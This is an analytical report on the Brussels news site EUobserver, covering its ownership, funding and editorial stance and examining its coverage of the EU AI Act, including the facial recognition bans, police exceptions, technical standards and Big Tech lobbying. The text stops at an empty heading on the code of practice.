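# EUobserver and its reporting on the EU AI Act

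## What EUobserver is, who owns it and what it stands for

EUobserver is an English-language online newspaper in Brussels that covers the European Union. Lisbeth Kirk, a Danish journalist, founded it in 2000. Since February 2026 it has belonged to Denník N, a Slovak publishing house majority-owned by its journalists and other staff. EUobserver has about seven journalists, and most of its articles are behind a paywall. Its readers include many EU officials and Brussels correspondents. It has covered the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024.

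### Founding, editors and readers

When the site opened in September 2000, most Europeans read about the EU in national newspapers, which covered it from a national point of view. In *Celebrate with us. EUobserver's 20 years of independent EU news*, Kirk recalled wanting to offer news "through a European lens" so that debate could cross borders, and credited the internet with making such a paper possible. The publisher was EUobserver.com ASBL, a non-profit association under Belgian law. An ASBL has members and a board but no shareholders, and it may not pay out its surplus to the members.

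Kirk edited the site and ran its business side until 2015. Eric Maurice followed as editor-in-chief, and Koert Debeuf took the post in 2019. Alejandro Tauber probably ran the newsroom from 2022 and kept only the publisher's job once Elena Sánchez Nicolás took over as editor-in-chief. *What EUobserver's buyout can teach publishers about growing a subscription model* (2026), a trade-press interview, describes him as editor-in-chief from 2022, but Tauber (2025) signed a New Year's note on EUobserver as publisher, and the site still gave him that title in July 2026. EUobserver announced a new editor-in-chief in 2025, its anniversary year, and Sánchez Nicolás was signing the newsletter in that role by February 2026. Tauber had previously been an editor at Motherboard, VICE magazine's technology site, and publisher of the technology news site TNW.

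Non-members usually see a headline and a few opening lines, then an invitation to subscribe. A subscription costs €90 a year or €11 a month, or €1 a month for readers under 25. Organisations pay €700 a year for five people and €1,000 for ten. EUobserver markets group subscriptions to government agencies, NGOs, foundations and consultancies as material for their policy positions, advocacy campaigns and investment decisions. The rest of the site's own income comes from advertising and donations.

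Its competitors have moved the same way. Georgi Gotev, in EUalive's *Euractiv becomes Rapporteur* (2026), reported that Euractiv, another long-standing Brussels news site, had changed its name and staked its future on paying subscribers. (Gotev's own site is a former Euractiv franchise that keeps its articles free, so it has a side in this.)

The usual evidence for EUobserver's influence is old. In 2008 the consultancy APCO polled 100 journalists in Brussels, and a third of them named EUobserver as a source of EU news, second only to the *Financial Times*. That poll had a margin of error of about nine points either way, and it predates Politico's European edition, which opened in 2015. In a survey by the polling firm ComRes and the agency ZN, 53 per cent of correspondents read the site at least once a week. ComRes polled again in 2016, with the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, and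 found that EU officials tended to prefer EUobserver as a source. None of these polls measured whether the site's reporting was accurate.

### The sale to Denník N

Tauber had expected subscriptions to be easy to sell, because the site was well known and a couple of thousand subscribers across 27 member states seemed a modest goal. In the interview on the buyout, he said that around seven journalists and a handful of interns, covering everything from foreign affairs to trade, could write only so many articles. That limited the number of visitors, only a small share of whom ever subscribed, and without more subscribers there was no money for more journalists.

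In 2025 EUobserver campaigned for 2,500 new members. It promised that once 1,000 had joined, it would publish 25 free investigations, write 25 explainers on EU policy and open the first ten years of its archive. At 2,500, members would also be able to vote on subjects to cover and sit in on editorial meetings.

The Slovak group Denník N bought EUobserver the following February. It did so through a new Belgian subsidiary, EUO BV, according to the press summaries in Ground News' *EUobserver joins journalist-owned publisher Denník N* (2026). The group promised to bring new technology to Brussels, and in return its Slovak readers would get articles from EUobserver. The deal was the group's first large step into the English-language market.

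Sánchez Nicolás (2026), in the site's newsletter, *EUobserver daily news*, introduced readers to the new owner, Denník N. It was started in 2014 by journalists who had left Slovakia's largest daily after an oligarch took it over. Its staff own around 80 per cent of it (the newsletter did not name the other holders), and its newsrooms in Bratislava and Prague have more than 200 journalists. Journalismfund Europe's *Denník N* (2025) gives a lower figure, 110 journalists among 130 staff, probably for the Slovak paper alone. It also reports more than 80,000 subscribers, in a country of 5.5 million people. That number helps explain the match, because Denník N had solved at home the problem EUobserver was stuck on.

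Sánchez Nicolás wrote that nothing would change for readers and that the newsroom would go on "making our own decisions about what and how to report", but in the same letter she told them to expect more articles from central and eastern Europe. The new chief executive, Tomáš Bella, co-founded EUobserver's owner, Denník N. Anton Protsiuk interviewed him for The Fix's *Denník N goes to Brussels* (2026). Bella runs the business, while EUobserver's own editor runs the newsroom.

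A newspaper can have much worse owners than other journalists. Sybera (2026), in *Battle-hardened Slovak Cinderella Picks a Groom from Brussels Ballroom*, made that point by comparing the deal with Paramount's acquisition of Warner Bros., which put the Polish broadcaster TVN under the control of a billionaire family. Still, buyers of newspapers usually promise independence at the time of the sale, and that promise is tested only when the newsroom wants to publish something the owner would rather it didn't.

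Traffic and subscription revenue have since grown, according to the buyout interview, which puts unique visitors at more than 600,000 by June 2026, up from around 400,000 in March. The period is not stated, but publishers normally count unique visitors by the month, so the figures are probably monthly. The rise is consistent with Tauber's explanation of the earlier trouble, but it doesn't prove that the purchase solved it, because three months is a short time and a news site's traffic varies with the news.

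EUobserver no longer looks like a non-profit in the ordinary sense of the word. In December 2025, its *About Us* page still described the site as "a non-profit media" and listed grants from the Adessium Foundation, the Fondation Nicolas Puech, the Tides Foundation and the Schöpflin Stiftung. By May 2026, its *Contact & About Us* page no longer used the word "non-profit" or listed the foundations. The site now relied "mainly on subscribers" rather than on "members", and its publisher was EUO BV. A BV is a private limited company, which has shareholders and may pay them dividends.

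Yet as late as August 2026, EUobserver's membership page still called it a non-profit and said that corporations and billionaires did not own it. By June, its page for advertisers had already dropped "non-profit" and ruled out the state and billionaires as owners, but not corporations. The advertisers' page was the accurate one, because another company owns EUO BV. Perhaps nobody remembered to update the membership page, but it asks for money on the ground that all support "goes straight back into reporting", and the new legal form does not by itself guarantee that.

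### The declared stance, and some grounds for doubt

EUobserver tells prospective members that it reports "through the lens of universal fundamental rights", in plain language and from a pan-European perspective, and that it wants to equip citizens and institutions to hold "the EU establishment" to account. It also looks for "topical news deserts", its term for niche policy debates, complicated scandals and cross-border questions that commercial papers neglect because few people click on them. It lists independence from parties, governments and corporate interests among its principles. It also promises to defend the core values of the European project, under the heading of democracy, the rule of law and human rights.

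An editorial focus like this affects which question a reporter asks first. When police want to use a camera that recognises faces, someone who starts from fundamental rights will ask whom it might wrong. A business reporter may first ask what a restriction would cost the manufacturer, and a police chief will want to know how many suspects the camera finds. All of these are fair questions, but a reader who relies on EUobserver alone can expect to read most about the first.

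EUobserver's list of its own achievements gives an idea of how far its stance can go. Much of the list is ordinary investigative work, such as its report that a pension scheme for members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had invested in weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels. But EUobserver also counts it as a success that its coverage of attempts to cut NGO funding "helped mobilise pro-democracy forces to push back", which makes it a participant in that dispute as well as a reporter on it. On the day of the sale, its newsletter put a verdict in the headline: "Why rightwing inquiry into Europe's NGOs was never about transparency". This doesn't make the facts in its articles wrong, but readers may need to look elsewhere for the other side's case. That is relevant to the AI Act because NGOs of the same kind campaigned on it.

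EUobserver's funding raises a smaller doubt. The site takes no money from EU institutions and pledges never to accept any from the tobacco or defence industries, or from anyone who does not respect its editorial independence. The pledge does not exclude technology companies, so EUobserver, which sells advertising, could run advertisements for a company whose AI products it covers, as long as that company respected its editorial independence. EUobserver has also told readers that the developer of a chatbot trained on EU documents added EUobserver articles to the training data, but neither this nor the advertising policy shows that anyone distorted a story.

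EUobserver's founder, Lisbeth Kirk, was Brussels correspondent and editor of the Danish paper *Notat* from 1983 to 1992, according to the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Lisbeth Kirk*. *Notat* began in the campaign around Denmark's 1972 referendum on joining the European Community and became one of the Danish Eurosceptics' main publications, according to the biography in EUI's *Bonde, Jens-Peter*. Bonde edited the paper in the 1970s and then sat as an MEP for almost 30 years. He was Kirk's husband, according to Timbro, a Swedish free-market think tank, and *RIP Jens-Peter Bonde, Europe's 'Mr Transparency'*, an obituary from the British Eurosceptic campaign CIBUK. In March 2000, six months before EUobserver opened, Bonde was one of three leaders of a Eurosceptic group in the Parliament and called it "the only opposition group" there, Agence Europe's *Resolutely anti-Community press conference*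 (2000) reported.

EUobserver's founder, Kirk, came out of the Danish Eurosceptic press and was close to Bonde, one of the best-known critics of the EU. It would be a mistake to read today's articles in that light, because Bonde left the Parliament in 2008 and died in 2021, the site has had several editors since Kirk, and it now promises to defend the values of the European project. If anything survives from those years, it may be the interest in transparency, a cause Bonde was also known for in the Parliament.

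Besides its own reporting, EUobserver runs an opinion platform for outside writers, with a separate contact, Matthew Tempest. It prints a disclaimer under their articles saying that the views are the author's, not EUobserver's, and anyone quoting the site needs to check for it. If a campaigner or lobbyist writes there that a law has failed, that is good evidence of the writer's opinion, but it shows little more about EUobserver's position than that it considered the article worth publishing.

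The disclaimer has limits, because editors still choose whom to publish, and opinion and reporting can appear close together. In the newsletter of 17 February 2026, a piece arguing that Europe fails to audit the information its citizens get from AI appeared directly above a news item about European leaders travelling to an AI summit in India.

### How the EU makes a law, and how the AI Act sorts uses of AI

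With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. In the Parliament, one MEP, the rapporteur, steers the text through the committee in charge, while the Council works out its own version. Neither body can pass the law alone, so their negotiators and the Commission meet in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings meant to produce a single text, on which the Parliament and the Council then vote. The public sees the opening positions and the result but learns what happens in between largely through leaks, so a small newsroom with good contacts can be useful there.

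The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for and how much harm that use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2026), an official guide to the law, lists four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Another of the bans, which has exceptions, stops police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people live and at a distance by their face, gait or another bodily trait. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. The EU added it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act that year.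 The next level is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. These are legal, but the companies that make them and the organisations that use them must meet strict duties. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to be recognisable as AI, and the Act leaves most other uses alone. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate rules. The Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk where it does not ban it, and much of the fight over the law was about which police uses to ban and which to treat as high-risk.

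## Reporting on facial recognition and the making of the AI Act

### From the white paper to the Commission's proposal

EUobserver was covering facial recognition more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on artificial intelligence, setting out policy ideas before any law was drafted. A leaked draft had suggested a five-year ban on facial recognition in public places, but the published paper left it out. EUobserver's report opened with the criticism the Commission faced for this omission, according to an extract that the civil liberties group Statewatch posted under EUobserver's headline, *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*.

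The extract first quotes Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, who said it was urgent to prevent mass surveillance that nobody fully understood. It then quotes the Commission's vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, who promised a debate on "the specific circumstances, if any, which might justify the use" of the technology.

Other outlets also described a retreat, including The Irish Times in *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech* and The Next Web in the openly annoyed *Oh great, the EU has ditched its facial recognition ban* (2020). All three headlines made the original idea sound firmer than it was. The Next Web quoted a *Financial Times* source who said that the early draft "floated the idea" of a ban, which falls short of a plan. Vestager's "if any" also left open the possibility that no circumstances would justify using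 the technology.

Kate Saslow of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin think tank, made the campaigners' complaint in an opinion piece for EUobserver. She argued that the EU had missed a big opportunity to lead on AI regulation and should reopen the debate on a moratorium, according to SNV's summary, *EU is 'Wild West' Compared to US on Facial Recognition Rules*. San Francisco had barred its police from using the technology in 2019, which gave the comparison some basis, but "Wild West" was too strong because EU data protection law already covered the police. The European Parliament later noted in its resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021) that many tools in use outside the EU would be illegal under that law. The piece ran as opinion, so the label should not be attributed to EUobserver.

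EUobserver covered the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act in *EU seeks global AI leadership with new rules*, written by Elena Sánchez Nicolás, now the editor-in-chief. The article opens with the expected growth of AI and the EU's chance to challenge American and Chinese dominance, then recalls earlier EU plans for research, data and business cooperation. Fundamental rights come third, in a sentence that cuts off midway for non-members. The caption gives the maximum fine, €30m or 6 per cent of a company's global turnover. The opening could have come from a business paper, so the site's declared rights-based stance evidently doesn't determine how every story starts.

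The proposal would have banned police from identifying people in real time in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of crime and missing children, preventing terrorist attacks or other imminent threats to life, and tracing suspects in serious crimes. The argument for this design is that it makes prohibition the rule, so police who want an exception have to justify it, normally in advance, to somebody outside the force.

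Critics thought the exceptions were too generous. The EU's data protection supervisor wanted a full ban, according to Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough*. Amnesty International UK complained of "many loopholes" in *EU proposed legislation on artificial intelligence falls short*. One was that the ban covered only live identification, so police could still run the same software on recorded footage.

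### The October 2021 vote, closely read

Parliament took a position on police facial recognition long before it had one on the AI Act. In October 2021 it voted on a resolution on police use of AI drafted by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian MEP from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). The resolution was not binding. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* (2021), the Commission had three months either to propose a law or to explain why it would not. The vote showed the Commission and national governments what a majority of MEPs would probably demand in the coming negotiations.

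The resolution contained three separate demands that are easy to run together:

- a moratorium on police systems that identify people by their faces, except to identify victims of crime. It would last until the technology met standards on rights and bias, the law had strict safeguards, and there was evidence that police needed it;
- a permanent ban on recognising people in public by *other* features, such as gait or voice;
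- a ban on any police processing of biometric data, faces included, that leads to mass surveillance in public places.

MEPs adopted it by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary.

Non-members can read the headline, a photo caption and two full paragraphs of EUobserver's *MEPs back EU facial-recognition ban for police*, also by Sánchez Nicolás. According to the first paragraph, Parliament had backed a moratorium, "ducking" an attempt by centre-right MEPs to "torpedo" a ban on the "intrusive" technology in public spaces. Those MEPs belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament.

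The EPP members had tabled an amendment. Mangin, in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*, a report for the news agency Agence Europe, described the same events in ordinary parliamentary language, writing that MEPs had "rejected" amendments that some EPP members had "tabled" to "remove" the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance. "Torpedo" isn't false, since the amendment would have removed that demand, but it makes a routine move sound like sabotage. "Ducking" is wrong, because Parliament voted on the amendment and rejected it by 403 votes to 259. That count comes from *Historic moment*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who worked on the resolution for the Greens/EFA group.

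The article does not attribute the word "intrusive" to anyone, so it is the reporter's own. Most people on either side would probably have accepted it, because software that identifies passers-by does intrude on their privacy. They disagreed about whether catching a terrorist or finding a child could justify the intrusion, so a reader who sees the word without any mention of those purposes gets only half of the argument.

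The caption is weaker than the prose. It cites an unnamed "recent survey" for the claim that "most Europeans (55 percent)" oppose facial recognition in public spaces. The figure probably comes from a March 2021 YouGov poll, which the Greens/EFA group publicised in Patrick Breyer's *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*. YouGov polled ten of the 27 member states, and the 55 per cent were a share of "respondents that take a position". If even one in ten respondents took no position, opponents made up less than half of the whole sample (0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495). The caption omits these details and the fact that one side in the vote had been promoting the figure.

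The second paragraph cites warnings from EU privacy watchdogs, the UN and several NGOs. Breyer's press release on the amendment lists the same three, in the same order, as supporters of a ban. That may be coincidence, since all of them had publicly criticised the technology. Still, the text before the paywall includes no arguments from any police force, government or EPP member.

Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, a free article in The Parliament Magazine, did better on this. It quoted two EPP members and the home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, beside several supporters of the resolution, and reported that all but seven EPP members had voted against. (It also gave the majority as 71 votes, when Parliament's count makes it 129.)

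EUobserver described MEPs' position on facial recognition more carefully than Parliament's own press office did. The press release, *Use of artificial intelligence by the police*, said MEPs wanted a permanent ban on "the automated recognition of individuals in public spaces". But the resolution's permanent ban on recognition applied to features other than faces, and MEPs asked for a moratorium on police facial recognition. EUobserver used "ban" in its headline but correctly used "moratorium" in its first sentence. The press release also left out the attempt to delete the surveillance ban and quoted only Vitanov, who called the result "a huge win for all European citizens", while EUobserver reported that the resolution had been contested.

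EUobserver dated the adoption to Tuesday 5 October, but Parliament dates it to 6 October. MEPs probably voted on Tuesday evening and heard the result the next day.

### The case for a ban and the case for exceptions

One argument for a ban is that facial recognition systems make mistakes. The resolution warned that even a small rate of false matches can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station and ten of them are on a police watchlist. A system that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will raise about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. The resolution added that many such systems misidentify women, children, older people and ethnic minorities more often than others.

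Better software would weaken that argument, so it fits a moratorium, under which the police wait until the systems are good enough. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP from the liberal Renew group, made a similar point in the 2021 debate, when he called AI a tool to invest in "until it is good enough to serve our values".

The argument for a permanent ban doesn't depend on accuracy. According to the resolution, criminal law reacts to offences and does not assume that everyone is dangerous and needs watching. People also have a right not to be identified without a compelling reason. Even a perfectly accurate camera searching for one face must scan every face that passes. Breyer added that people who feel watched are less likely to protest or speak freely.

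The EPP and many governments could answer with particular cases, such as one where police have good reason to think a kidnapper is about to bring a child through a certain station. Under a full ban, no judge could let them use the cameras there to look for that child, however brief the search and however quickly they deleted everyone else's data. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian EPP member, said in the 2021 debate that it was "too easy to ask for bans" without considering what police face. Johansson, who shared some of the worries about rights, called AI a necessary tool.

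Those who wanted exceptions to a ban gave strong examples but little evidence. Johansson pointed to the quick arrest of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, but in Rogal's account she credited "smart, digital technology", which need not mean live facial recognition. Breyer said real-time biometric surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack. Even if he was right, that doesn't address the search for a missing child, which I think is the hardest case for supporters of a full ban. Their best reply is that police can run an emergency search only if the cameras and software are already in place, and a government that has paid for them will be tempted to find more uses.

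### How the full ban became a partial one

By spring 2023 Parliament was settling its own version of the AI Act, with Tudorache as one of its two lead negotiators. EUobserver reported that some EPP and Renew members disliked parts of the proposed list of bans, while the Greens and socialists were more favourable, according to Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*. Tudorache told the site he would hold his breath "until the last second".

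Negotiators from all seven political groups had agreed on a total ban on live identification in public, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023). The EPP nevertheless tried to add exceptions, first in committee in May and again when the full Parliament voted on 14 June. Its amendment would have let police use live identification in three situations with a judge's approval. The European Conservative's *Biometric Surveillance Ban Upheld as EU Parliament Adopts AI Act* gave counter-terrorism and child abduction as the group's main reasons. Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch MEP who coordinated the amendment, defended the Commission's original text as "very balanced", Agence Europe reported. Tudorache replied that the other groups did not want facial recognition throughout the EU.

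MEPs kept the full ban by 335 votes to 235, as Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023) reported for Euronews. They then adopted the whole text by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The European Conservative, whose politics differ greatly from EUobserver's, wrote that MEPs had "squashed" a "last-minute push" by the EPP, so strong verbs don't reliably show which side a Brussels reporter is on.

Parliament needed the governments' agreement to keep that ban, and the Council's position had stopped short of a ban. The trilogue in December 2023 ended in a compromise. Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described "narrow exceptions" for police. *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by ECNL, a group that works on civil society law, called the result a partial ban with significant exceptions. Mher Hakobyan said in Amnesty International's *EU* that the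 three institutions had "in effect greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". ECNL's description is the most accurate of the three. Parliament adopted the final law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *EU* (2024), a criticism of the outcome by the campaign group ARTICLE 19.

### What the law allows police to do

The AI Act forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for three purposes:

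- to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to locate or identify suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and terrorism, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may look only for specific people, and a court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The exceptions also take effect only in countries that pass a national law allowing them, so a government that wants no live facial recognition can decline to pass one.

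The AI Act's rules on facial recognition leave room for argument, as a dispute in Italy shows. In July 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that using AI to follow people's daily movements through public places was clearly forbidden, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Government sources replied that Italy would continue to respect the Act, and a parliamentary committee postponed its vote on a draft decree. By October Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026). The system can be lawful despite the ban if police use it only for the purposes the Act lists and with the approvals it requires.

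The rules for recorded footage are looser. The deal that negotiators announced appeared to limit searches of such footage to serious cross-border crimes, and La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* counted that limit as one of the few good points. According to Patrick Breyer's *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, the limit was removed during the final drafting.

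The adopted law neither bans searching recordings nor lists the crimes that justify it. It treats the software as a high-risk system and bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. Police looking for a particular suspect must get approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. They don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, objected to searches without court approval, according to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*.

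Searches of recorded footage may not deserve the lighter treatment. A live system shows police where someone is now, while a search of stored footage can show where that person has been for weeks, including at which demonstrations, clinics or churches. The better argument for the difference is that detectives have always gone through recordings after a crime, and the software speeds up work they would otherwise do by eye.

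In January 2025, shortly before the bans took effect, EUobserver returned to how the exceptions had got into the law. Its summary of an Investigate Europe investigation, which was based on internal documents, began "Governments successfully lobby for freedom to surveil citizens in public spaces". The original article, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation*, described secret lobbying by France and other member states to give police and border authorities more freedom.

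"Lobby" is an odd word for what governments did in the Council. Companies and campaigners lobby because they have no vote on a law, but the Council was half of the legislature, and its governments were entitled to press for the text they wanted. It is fairer to criticize the secrecy. Anyone could look up how the Parliament had voted on facial recognition, but French voters learned what their own government had asked for only through leaked documents.

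## Reporting and opinion on tech lobbying and the loosening of digital rules

In spring 2023, while MEPs were still arguing about police cameras, EUobserver published *AI Act — leaving oversight to the techies will not protect rights*, an opinion piece by Ansari and Marda, who both worked for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. They objected to the role of technical standards in the AI Act. Non-members can read only the headline, the first lines and a photo caption. According to the caption, "these technical elements" will directly affect people's right to privacy, and in turn their rights to protest, due process, health and work.

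### How standards fill in the law

The AI Act states its duties for high-risk systems in general terms. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must, for example, train it on sufficiently representative data and check those data for bias. The Act doesn't say how representative is enough, or how to measure bias. Harmonised standards supply that detail, in four steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, to write standards for particular duties in the Act.
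2. A committee of experts drafts them. National standards institutes send the experts, many of whom work for companies, and then vote on the draft.
3. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, the law presumes that a product that follows the standard meets the duties it covers.

Companies may ignore a standard, but then they have to prove compliance another way. For some products, such as biometric identification systems, makers may do their own assessment only if they have applied the standards in full. Otherwise they need an outside body to do it.

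A technical choice can therefore settle a question of rights. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required diploma. Software that shortlists those 80 people treats everyone with a diploma alike, but it picks 50% of the men and 30% of the women. It would pass a bias test that compares applicants with the same qualifications, but fail one that compares the shares of men and women selected. An engineer can explain the difference, but the choice between the tests depends on what people think is fair, which is the objection in Ansari and Marda's headline. Campaign groups can take part in the drafting, but it takes years of meetings, and the European consumer and trade union bodies that attend have no vote.

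There is also a good case for leaving such detail to engineers. Few MEPs could write a test method, and one fixed in law would soon be out of date. The EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices through standards for decades. Standards give manufacturers one set of tests for 27 countries and regulators something definite to enforce, whereas a duty to be "accurate" protects nobody until someone decides how to measure accuracy. The Commission can also reject a poor standard or write its own specifications. These arguments support letting engineers design the measurements, but they don't give engineers any special claim to decide how much error or bias the public should accept. A standard often sets both the measurement and the acceptable level.

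### What EUobserver has published on Big Tech

Non-members can read few of EUobserver's articles on tech lobbying in full. One news story, of 29 October 2025, was headlined "Big Tech lobbying of Brussels now €151m a year, new study finds". LobbyControl (2025), a German group that monitors lobbying, shared the story and its summary on social media. LobbyControl had written the study with Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that opposes corporate influence on the EU. According to the summary, the spending has risen 33 per cent since 2023, and the companies, backed by the American government, "hope to push the EU Commission" while it simplifies its digital rules. The summary doesn't attribute this claim about the companies' motive to anyone, though it may well be true.

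Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, covered the same study for Euronews and gave the rise as more than 50 per cent in four years. Both figures are right because they measure from different years. The total was €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. The headlines also differ in how they present the study, with EUobserver using "finds" and Euronews using "claims".

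The spending figures come from the EU's transparency register, where companies and associations declare their own budgets. Some declare too little. In October 2025 LobbyControl reported that the association Allied for Startups had to correct its entry after a complaint. The €151 million figure may therefore be an underestimate, but it covers lobbying on all subjects, not just AI. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that the industry had about 890 lobbyists, who held 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025.

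An EUobserver news item from January 2025 led with the Commission's position that a data-transfer deal with the United States was still in force, despite reports that Donald Trump had "eviscerated" the American watchdog involved.

In the same month, EUobserver published a much harsher opinion piece, *Why Ireland is the Achilles heel of the EU’s fightback against Big Tech* (2025), by Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi. Under EU data protection law, the regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads most cases against it. For Meta, Google and Apple, that country is Ireland. Domínguez de Olazábal argued that the Irish regulator had decided just four of the 196 cases it led, and that it fined companies mainly when its European counterparts forced it to.

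The figure of four in 196 dated from 2021 and was more than three years old. In 2023 the regulator had fined Meta €1.2 billion, but this is still consistent with the article's account because the board of European regulators had ordered the fine.

EUobserver wrote about Ireland again shortly before the country took over the Council's rotating presidency in July 2026. *Ireland's EU presidency raises conflict-of-interest concerns over Big Tech regulation* presented activist Johnny Ryan's view that Ireland was too close to Big Tech companies to lead talks on tech laws and should step aside. *The Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Dempsey and Marchese, 2026) reports that more than fifty academics made the same request in an open letter on 9 July, without success.

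Tech Policy Press' *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda Is Really Set* defended Ireland by pointing out that France had chaired talks on farm policy in 2022 although it receives more EU farm money than any other country, and nobody had asked it to stand down. The comparison shows that Ireland's critics are asking for something new, but not that either arrangement was wise. The better defence is that the country holding the presidency sets agendas and chairs meetings but gets no extra vote.

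In another opinion piece, *How the EU should stand up to Trump's Tech Bros oligarchy*, think-tank analysts Folkman and von Thun warned that Europe would become a "digital vassal state" if it gave up its tech rules to please Trump. Like Ryan and the writers from ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, they wanted the EU to be firmer with the industry.

### What 565 meetings can show

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 565 meetings between MEPs and business interests on the AI Act. The number probably comes from the group's February 2023 report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). According to the group's later report, *Byte by byte*, business accounted for 56 per cent of MEPs' meetings on AI from 2019 to 2022. If the 565 meetings cover the same years, MEPs declared about 1,000 meetings on AI in all (565 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1,009).

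Business had a larger share of meetings in 2023. By mid-October MEPs had registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings, 84 of them (87 per cent) with business. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the business share of the Commission's meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent. This figure is probably lower because it covers the whole year.

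These are rough counts. The group included a meeting if its title or a related field mentioned AI, so it would have counted a meeting about AI in hospitals but missed one about the Act listed as "digital policy". Until late 2023, only MEPs with a leading role on a law had to publish their meetings. But the imbalance is too large to be an artefact of the method, since the group would have to have misclassified 47 of the 185 business meetings for the business share to fall below half.

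The meeting counts are good evidence of access. MEPs who had to understand a difficult technical law heard about it mostly from people with a commercial interest. But the counts don't show who asked for a meeting, what anyone said or whether it changed a vote, and they give a meeting with Google the same weight as one with a small maker of medical software. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, met both OpenAI, which asked for "flexibility", and members of Microsoft's ethics team, who preferred voluntary commitments. She then described the meetings to Corporate Europe Observatory, which gives little reason to think the companies had persuaded her.

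A better test is to compare the companies' requests with the adopted law. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that Google and Microsoft sent to governments during the 2023 trilogue, and some of the requests in them can be compared this way.

| Request | What the adopted AI Act requires |
|---|---|
| Remove references to independent experts from the rules for large models (Microsoft) | No general duty to have outside experts test a model |
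| Refer to energy efficiency instead of environmental impact (Microsoft) | Developers must document energy use, but not wider environmental effects |
| Drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material (both) | Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training |
| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes (both) | Chatbots must be recognisable as AI |

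The companies got roughly what they wanted on the first two and lost on the others. Given these outcomes, *Byte by byte*, published before the final deal, overstated their success when it concluded that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in keeping out much-needed requirements.

Lobbying of national governments may have mattered more than meetings with MEPs. In its 2024 account, Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had "tipped the scales" by winning over their own governments. Neither was among the companies that met MEPs most often.

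Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that the law should address "the risk of the applications and not of the technology". The argument is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use of it, while a bank that assesses loans with the model knows how it is using it. The reply is that the bank can't fix a fault in the training data, which it has probably never seen. In an open letter, 150 European companies complained of "disproportionate compliance costs" and predicted that Europe would fall behind America in productivity.

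### The code of practice

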